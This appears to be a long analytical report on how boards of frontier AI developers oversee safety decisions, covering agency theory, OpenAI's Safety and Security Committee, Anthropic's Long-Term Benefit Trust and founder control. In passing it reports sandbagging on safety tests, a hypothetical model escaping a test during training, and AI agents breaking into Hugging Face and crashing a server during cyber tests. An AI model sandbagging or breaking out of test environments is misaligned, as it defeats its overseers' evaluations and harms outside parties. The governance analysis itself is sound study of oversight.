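In the 1980s, General Electric's head office ran mature businesses mainly through budgets and bonuses. It involved itself much more closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were new and good targets were hard to set. The parallel with AI developers is rough, but it suggests that boards should check safety decisions more closely than commercial ones.

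Agency theory in its usual form, like Fama and Jensen's account, is about losses to the owners. It misses cases in which the chief executive and the shareholders both favor taking too much risk with other people's safety. Suppose two more weeks of testing Heron would cost its developer $30 million in sales and have a 1% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. If everybody's losses count, waiting is worth $100 million on average, which is more than the lost sales. But if the company would pay for only $500 million of the damage, waiting is worth only $5 million to the company, and a chief executive who cares only about its finances should release Heron now.

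If a chief executive gave too little weight to the interests of people outside the company when deciding to release a model, detailed oversight would correct the decision only if the directors gave those interests more weight than he did. Public benefit status permits them to, but directors who think like investors could study all the evidence and still approve the release.

The last argument for checking the details is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a board can easily reverse a bad decision, it can let the chief executive act and correct the mistake later. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, though it can't undo the harm already done. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people will have copies. Replacing the chief executive after an accident may improve later decisions, but it won't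 remove those copies.

Stricter monitoring isn't always a sign of a stronger board, however. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) uses a theoretical model to show that powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may want more monitoring than shareholders do. It also finds that a chief executive may protect his position by choosing complex projects, which widen the gap between what he knows and what the board knows. Frontier AI is complex enough to create this gap even if the chief executive doesn't seek out complexity.

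### What a vote is worth without information

Detailed oversight also assumes that the board's right to approve gives it some control, which may not be true. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why by distinguishing "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision. A board can have formal authority while its chief executive has real authority.

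In their model, a principal and an agent must choose one project from several, or none. Each can spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she accepts any project the agent proposes, because one she picked herself could be worse, even though she knows he may have chosen it for his own benefit.

The value of the vote can be written down. Let *B* be the board's payoff from its favourite project, *E* the chance that the board is informed, and *e* the chance that the chief executive is. Let *α* be the fraction of *B* the board gets on average when the chief executive has his way. Leaving out the cost of finding things out, a board that keeps the right to decide expects

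*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

A board that gives the right away expects

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

The board's vote is worth *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*, where *E* and *e* are the chances that the board and the chief executive are informed, *B* is the board's best payoff, and *α* is the share of *B* the board gets when the chief executive chooses. The vote matters only when both sides are informed and want different things. Suppose a busy board has a 5% chance of being informed, the chief executive has a 90% chance, and *α* is 80%. The vote is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.9% of *B*. If the board's chance of being informed rose to 50%, the vote would be worth ten times as much. Heron's board would have gained far more from better information than from more rights of approval.

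In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects his principal to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. They conclude that it can be best for the principal to have slightly too much to do, because this stops her interfering. An overloaded board can therefore have benefits as well as drawbacks.

But they distinguish their case from one like embezzlement, where everybody knows in advance which action is wrong and more monitoring makes the agent behave better. Breaking the company's own safety framework is closer to embezzlement, while designing a new safeguard is closer to the case they study. A board could therefore check closely whether managers followed the framework without discouraging them much from inventing better safeguards.

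The model's main result also assumes that the agent's preferred project will, on average, do the principal no harm, which is often untrue of safety decisions. Aghion and Tirole say in a footnote that if one option would clearly hurt the principal, she can respond to being uninformed by refusing to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules out that option. A board that can't assess an AI model might likewise decline to approve a release until it had seen proof that the safeguards worked.

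This requires "hard" information, which the other side can verify. Heron's 7% looked hard, but it depended on a choice about how to count nine runs, and the directors couldn't see that choice. The board could have made the figure harder to slant by asking for the success rate under each reasonable way of counting, which would have produced both 7% and 11.5%. Someone would have had to know to ask for this, and how directors without technical training might learn to do that is a separate and large question.

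Zico Kolter, the computer scientist and OpenAI director who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, said in an interview that the committee could do things like "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most...*). He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or demand changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

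His account describes formal authority but doesn't show how much real authority goes with it. Counting delays wouldn't show that either, because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. A committee that had never delayed anything might therefore have great influence or none.

### Three decisions

A routine release is the easiest case. Suppose Heron's developer wants to ship a slightly faster version that scores well below every danger threshold. Such updates are common, and a board that approved each one would need many extra meetings or end up approving them unread. High-trust delegation is clearly better here. Aghion and Tirole describe a suitable form, in which the agent acts without permission and the principal steps in afterwards only if it would lose more by letting him continue than by stopping him. The weakness is that the chief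 executive decides what counts as routine. The board can limit this discretion by writing down a test in advance, for example that any large rise in a dangerous capability makes a release non-routine.

Directors have more reason to check the details when a model is the company's first above a danger threshold. Suppose Heron's successor takes over 40% of the simulated networks, so the framework requires stronger safeguards before release. The company has never handled such a model, outsiders would bear most of the harm, and a mistake might be permanent. The decision is also rare enough that directors can spend a whole day on it. They should make it themselves rather than leave it to the chief executive, and withhold approval until someone has shown them that the safeguards withstand attack.

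Directors should also start checking early. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, and note that directors who wait for the finished annual report usually have to accept it. A board that first hears about a successor model a week before launch will probably approve it, whatever the board's formal powers.

Adams and Ferreira's problem remains, because a chief executive who expects a long inquiry has a reason to prefer the count that keeps a model below the threshold. In this case, the better remedy is to make the threshold and the counting rule precise before anyone knows the results, rather than to make the board friendlier.

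It is harder to say whether a board should delegate the decision to pause training, because the answer depends on who wants the pause. Suppose the successor escapes from a test during training, and the safety team asks for a three-month halt that would let a rival take customers. If the chief executive agrees, high-trust delegation works well because he can stop the run that afternoon. A rule requiring the board's approval would slow him down and give directors worried about market share a chance to refuse.

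If the chief executive disagrees with a request for a halt, he carries on. Reserving the decision to pause for the board would not help, because he has made no proposal for the directors to vote on, and they may never learn that anyone asked.

A board could let the chief executive pause work on his own authority but require him to get its approval before restarting work or refusing a pause that the head of the safety team has formally requested. It makes sense to make refusing harder than pausing, because an unnecessary pause would cost the company money, while a mistaken refusal could hurt people outside it. The rule would still depend on the head of the safety team being willing to make a formal request against the wishes of the chief executive, who sets her pay.

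## What can OpenAI's directors overrule?

OpenAI's directors can stop the company from releasing any model, including one that has passed all of its safety tests. They do this through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has formally asked for a delay at least twice. The committee's power over training and internal use is less clear, and its members depend largely on OpenAI's managers to tell them about the decisions they could overrule.

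### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI has had two boards since it restructured in October 2025. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the other governs OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models, with Sam Altman as its chief executive. KPBS (2025) reported that the Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

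The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares rather than through the size of its stake. OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). While the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or change its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.

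When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's. A parent board with separate members could be a strong check on the chief executive, but Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the plan, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the overlap seriously weakens the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. If the Foundation's directors lost confidence in the company's board, most of them would have to vote to remove themselves from it.

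Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sits on both. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY would join both boards. The two banks are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI had promised that within a year it would have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and it appears to have met that deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September.

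### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after an earlier board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical leaders also joined, including the chief scientist and head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and several of its members were reviewing work they were responsible for.

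That changed in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC would become an independent committee chaired by Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman and the company's staff were no longer members. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

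The attorneys general of Delaware and California turned this arrangement into a commitment to the state. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everybody. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Both officials reviewed the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version on certain conditions. Those listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include the following:

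- The SSC stays with the Foundation. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must "consider only the mission" and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company, but has "full observation rights" at meetings of its board and committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get.

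The California memorandum also requires a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt a release, because managers must come to the committee before acting, whereas a release that the committee can only halt goes ahead unless members know about it and act in time. California's terms therefore make at least some safety decisions at OpenAI reserved decisions. But the contract isn't public, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as a safety or security matter.

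The rule about the mission is stricter than the balancing that ordinary public benefit law requires. If more testing would delay a model, OpenAI's directors couldn't count the lost sales as a reason to release it. But Altman could argue that a delay would hurt the mission, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead or because OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for research. The directors would then have to judge how much of his argument was about the mission and how much reflected commercial pressure.

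### The path of a release decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. Each capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

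A release decision then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write a report on what the model can do, including anything unusual that affects how to read the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger protection.
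4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The SSC oversees the decision. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, it can reverse a decision to release by halting the release.

The advisory group only makes recommendations, so the company's executives can overrule its safety experts. In this process, only the SSC can overrule the executives.

OpenAI's process might have caught the problem with Heron. The Preparedness Framework covers "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. It suggests that testers either find a method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. For Heron, a cautious estimate would have counted the nine abandoned runs as successes and put the model over the threshold, so an advisory group that followed this suggestion would probably have asked for stronger safeguards.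 The SSC could have stopped the release even at 7%, but its members would have needed a reason to think 7% was too low.

Because the SSC is free to ignore the thresholds, it could also refuse to let OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI do this if the rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A chief executive worried about losing customers would have an obvious interest in those judgements favouring weaker safeguards.

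### Rules that OpenAI is rewriting

The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2025 text still seems to be in force.

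That text requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified the safeguards such a model needs, but it doesn't specify them. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. It has since classed its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks, and Not For Private Gain objects that it did so without publishing the missing standards. OpenAI described the protections it was using for Astra, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, but the SSC had no published standard for judging whether they were enough.

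In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's AI law and the EU Code. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version that largely covers models released outside the company. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for violating the newer document. If the critics are right, OpenAI's promises about models it uses only internally have less legal force, so the SSC must do more of the checking.

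### Which decisions reach the committee?

The SSC's powers are clearest for major releases. The table compares the process in the Preparedness Framework with what OpenAI and the attorneys general have published about the committee.

| Decision | Process in the Preparedness Framework | Published role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Major release | Tests, then a recommendation, then a decision by leadership | Leadership briefs it, and it can delay or halt the release |
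| Minor update | Usually no new safeguards, unless capability rises unexpectedly | It can halt the release, but OpenAI hasn't promised a briefing |
| Internal use | The same process as a release, for agents that are a large step forward | It oversees safety practices, and the approval right may apply |
| Training | A halt at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards | It oversees development, and the approval right may apply |
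| New safety framework | Periodic review and updates | OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its new integrated framework |

The SSC's oversight clearly includes training, because the agreements refer to model "development and deployment". It is less clear whether the SSC can order a training run to stop, because the agreements only mention halting a release. A broad reading of the approval right would cover training and internal use, while a narrow one might leave both to Altman. In unclear cases, the advisory group, a body of company leaders, has the final say on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, so it partly controls which models get a full review.

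In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Not For Private Gain lists two earlier points at which a different decision might have prevented the break-in. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Neither decision involved a release, and the public record doesn't show whether anybody told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about them.

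### What the committee knows

OpenAI's leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would also hear regularly from members of the safety and security teams, which could give it a source of information besides leadership. But OpenAI hasn't published how often the committee meets with these staff, who chooses them, or whether their managers attend.

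Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see what its directors see. These observation rights help him if managers tell the company's board more than they tell the Foundation, but not if they withhold the same information from both. If Heron's chief executive had left the nine runs off the slide for the company's directors, Kolter would have seen the same slide.

The SSC has more relevant expertise than most boards. Kolter and Christiano both research AI, so they could probably have debated how to count Heron's runs if somebody had raised the question. But the members appear to have little help finding such problems. They all serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September. OpenAI has published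 no budget for the committee. When a lawyer asked Taylor at a trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety".

The Foundation could change this under the California memorandum, which requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for a few testers who report only to it, and Altman couldn't refuse on his own. But the decision would belong to the whole Foundation board, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. Like Heron's board, the committee would probably gain more from having its own testers than from another veto.

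### Has the committee used its power?

In 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether the SSC had ever held back a model. In May 2026, testifying in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for information before its final review had also delayed the model. He said managers had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain published these extracts from the transcript and, though critical of OpenAI, found them encouraging.

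The testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC has some real authority. Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that major models normally wait for the committee before release. The delays caused by its questions suggest that managers would rather answer the committee than launch without it. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that Altman accepts the committee's judgement, or that the committee has asked only for delays he didn't much mind. There is no public case of the SSC blocking a release that management was determined to make.

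The OpenAI Foundation says that it controls the company and that the SSC governs safety across all of OpenAI. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. Critics now seem to have a stronger case that the public can't see how the committee uses its power over releases than that it has no such power. There is still no public example of the committee overruling anyone on training or internal use.

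The attorneys general can see more than the public. OpenAI must give California's attorney general a copy of the contract containing the approval right and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Senior company managers must be available to that office every quarter, while the directors on one of the Foundation's committees need to be available only twice a year. Neither side has published anything about these meetings.

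The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, the first of which was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the SSC had delayed models and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. The campaign also wanted confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

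## What can directors overrule at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?

Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and can legally overrule him on any safety decision. But the company doesn't appear to require him to get the board's approval before releasing a model. The boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have similar legal powers. However, founders control the shareholder vote at all three companies, and at Meta and SpaceX the controlling founder is also the chief executive.

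### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Investors learned in detail who would control the company from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Its five classes of shares separate votes from profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
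| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

Anthropic's founders can choose the three of its seven directors who are elected by the general vote (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). They hold their Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Dario Amodei therefore needs three other founders to agree before he can use the share. One of the founders is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair.

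The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects the other four directors. It has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic, and had one vacancy when the company filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must tell the board's nominating committee about new trustees in advance.

The trust has less control over one of its four seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates that director, but the nominating committee must consent before the director can join or be removed, and the founders will probably control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company"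 because the trust elects most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Amodei, the chief executive's sister, therefore has a say in who fills the trust seat that needs the committee's consent.

### Could the board dismiss Amodei?

Anthropic's board selects and oversees the chief executive, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust has no direct power to dismiss him and has to work through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

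Suppose Amodei releases a model against the advice of his safety staff, it causes serious harm, and the trustees want a new chief executive. They can fill three seats with people who agree, but dismissing him takes four of the seven votes. If the three directors elected by the founders all support him, the result depends on the seventh director, whom the trust can't replace without the nominating committee's consent. If the committee and the trust can't agree on anyone, the seat stays empty. A three–three vote then leaves Amodei in his job, because dismissal needs a majority.

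Directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the company announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was joining. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust still hadn't replaced him by 7 October. That left the board evenly split between three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

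Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he could have broken one over delaying a model. The trust's majority had therefore lasted only about a month, and the vacancy covered the summer when Anthropic dealt with break-ins by its models during tests. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing one person.

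The board could still dismiss Amodei if one of the directors elected by the founders turned against him. He could also lose the founders' support if four of the other six voted against him inside Founder LLC. He is therefore less secure than a founder who holds most of the votes himself.

### How founders and employees could change the trust

The trust can also lose its powers, because Anthropic always meant to be able to correct it if the experiment went wrong. Under the original rules, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power over the board (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

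Anthropic didn't publish the size of that majority, so *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, raised the suspicion that shareholders could override the trust fairly easily. It was also unclear which shareholders held the votes needed for an override. According to a news article that the critique quotes, Amazon and Google couldn't take part because neither owned voting shares.

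By October 2026 the answer was only slightly clearer. loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. He concluded that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed and reported that the trust could block important company decisions.

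The October filing partly showed who can overrule the trust. The founders and employees can do so together, according to thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. Employees probably take part through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. Mowshowitz says the number of Class E shares each employee holds depends almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

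Anthropic's employees are a better check on the founders than outside investors would be in one respect, because they know what goes on inside the company. But they would also have a lot to lose if the Long-Term Benefit Trust caused a crisis, and they might side with their chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed theirs in 2023. If the trust expected this, it would be reluctant to start a dispute it could lose.

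Founder control is meant to end once most of the co-founders have left, when their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares disappear. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for new shareholders to replace the directors quickly. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but probably only after AI has become far more powerful. If so, the trust will have the least power during the years when Anthropic makes its riskiest decisions.

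### The path of a safety decision

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It gives most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over that role in 2024. In the versions that applied from October 2024 to February 2026, a major release went through these steps:

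1. Staff test the model and report on whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability.
2. Colleagues, and sometimes outside experts, comment on the report.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model has reached that level, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether to release it.
4. If they decide to go ahead, they send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the LTBT before the release.

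The board and the trust received these documents but didn't have to approve the release. The Responsible Scaling Officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach of the policy that posed a material risk, and staff could report breaches to him anonymously. Only changes to the policy needed the board's approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed these changes, and the board had to consult the trust on them.

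Heron's directors would have learned more under these rules. The two staff who wanted another fortnight of testing could have said so in their comments, and the chief executive would have had to pass those comments to the board. The board would have heard about the nine abandoned runs only if a tester had thought them worth mentioning. Even then, the directors would have had to read the report, see why the runs mattered and object before the release date.

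The path also concentrates the decision in two people with much in common. Amodei and Kaplan each have a vote in Founder LLC, and each held more than 240 million Class A shares or options at the end of September, according to prospectus figures listed by Financial Express. Each holding was worth more than $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, but they may still want the shares to do well so that they can give more to charity. An independent risk officer with no large shareholding would be a stronger check at the third step.

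Anthropic's listing doesn't seem to have given its board a larger role. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, looked for a rule on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. He says he hasn't seen "any explicit mandate" that managers defer to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). By contrast, OpenAI has stated publicly that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

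The trust gets advance notice of some steps. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to warn it before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before a majority of the company's shares changed hands. loops assumes that the notice was meant to let the trust's directors try to stop such a step. Such notice would help if Anthropic planned to hand over a model's weights, but it wouldn't cover ordinary sales of access to a new model that runs on the company's own systems.

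Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft chief financial officer and White House official. The committee gives directors a regular time to discuss safety, which Blue Bell's board lacked. Its influence will depend on whether it sees evidence before Amodei and Kaplan decide.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

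In the clearest known case of Anthropic's board using its power over the safety framework, the company loosened its own rules. Anthropic wrote that the framework's first version, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company in this way.

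Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its plans for better safeguards.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, so it was hard to show convincingly that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competing over AI than in regulating it. Some of the strongest safeguards, especially those against theft by foreign states, looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't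 help anyone by stopping training while its competitors kept going.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, and a binding promise is meant to hold even when it becomes hard to keep. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason for a change, because a rule that nobody can apply doesn't bind anyone. But that ambiguity could also have justified a more cautious threshold, such as one based on the upper estimate, which would have put Heron over its limit.

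Under the policy's rules, the board had to approve the change after consulting the trust, which had a right to give its opinion but no separate veto over the policy. The board had six directors at the time. The trust had appointed three of them: Kreps, Liddell and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The others were the two Amodeis and Razavi, so the trust's appointees did not yet have a majority. Liddell had joined the board less than two weeks earlier.

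Under the old pledge, directors had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, which was a fairly simple question. Under version 3.0, they also have to judge how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is. Managers know much more about that than the board does, and to question the managers' assessment, directors would need information about other companies' unreleased models.

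Anthropic can still choose to pause, even without a pledge to do so. It warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and in November it postponed training its next model to strengthen safeguards. But the decision now depends much more on Amodei's judgment, a situation the 2023 policy was supposed to avoid.

The cost of a long pause has also grown. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual payments due in the year from 30 September at about $70.7 billion, out of roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could pay those bills through a pause of several months, but it would be paying for computers it wasn't fully using. Amazon and Google, which own about 15% and 13% of the company, can't vote on general matters but sell it much of its computing capacity.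 Zinner found contracts that give suppliers rights over financing and unpaid rent, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

### The dispute over Anthropic's board

Critics have mainly questioned the expertise and independence of the people who are supposed to hold Amodei to account. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny had been the trust's only AI safety experts, that nobody had replaced them, and that the trust was choosing directors from outside the field. Both were original members of the trust and had left by May of that year. Christiano, who went to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, is now one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

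The members have changed since then, but the trust still faces the same complaint. Its chair at the time of the listing was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Another trustee, Ben Bernanke, led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. In his newsletter on the October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". On this view, the trustees might notice that a company was badly run but not that it had misjudged a model's safety, so they would be unlikely to dismiss anyone for such a mistake.

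Anthropic argues that the trustees need backgrounds beyond AI safety, including national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, he said that how AI turns out would depend partly on the institutions people build around it. Daniela Amodei made a similar case for Narasimhan, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant because a drug company's chief executive has to decide on incomplete evidence whether a product is safe enough, and some harms are too rare to appear in trials. But drug companies have established trial methods and a regulator that must approve each drug, and frontier AI has no close equivalent of either.

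Anthropic's safety committee therefore seems to have less technical knowledge than OpenAI's. Narasimhan and Liddell would probably need an adviser to decide how to count Heron's nine abandoned runs. Amodei, whose decisions the other directors are supposed to check, is the Anthropic board member best qualified to judge the tests.

The critics' case against the trust's independence is more mixed. Frazier told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that the trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its five members. The founders helped select the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Frazier thought this might help preserve Anthropic's mission, or might raise questions about the trustees' independence. In October, loops also pointed out that the trust was party to a voting agreement that outsiders could not read and that might restrict whom it appoints. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor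 at Berkeley, thought the trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point.

Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake in the company, unlike most company board members. They can also choose directors without asking investors, and the founders can't simply vote those directors out. These are advantages over an ordinary founder-controlled company.

Defenders add that regular reports to the board and the trust provide meaningful oversight even without a vote. Managers have a reason to decide more carefully if they must explain a release in writing to people who could eventually replace them. A written warning also triggers the directors' duty of oversight. Hastings, now Anthropic's lead independent director, let Netflix's directors sit in on management meetings when he ran the company. Anthropic's directors would learn much more from a similar practice than from a finished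 report.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he recalls telling them that it couldn't. Investors wanted that assurance, but somebody worried about safety might want a board to be able to dismiss a successful chief executive suddenly.

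### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have nothing like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their shareholders elect all the directors in ordinary votes, which the founders can win because they hold special shares with extra votes.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes, and both are directors. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, controls only a small fraction. The board could therefore dismiss him over a safety decision if the founders agreed, but would find it very hard without their support. Alphabet has this possible check and Meta doesn't, because Alphabet's chief executive doesn't control the majority of votes. But Brin has also worked on Google's Gemini models, so he might be judging decisions he helped to make.

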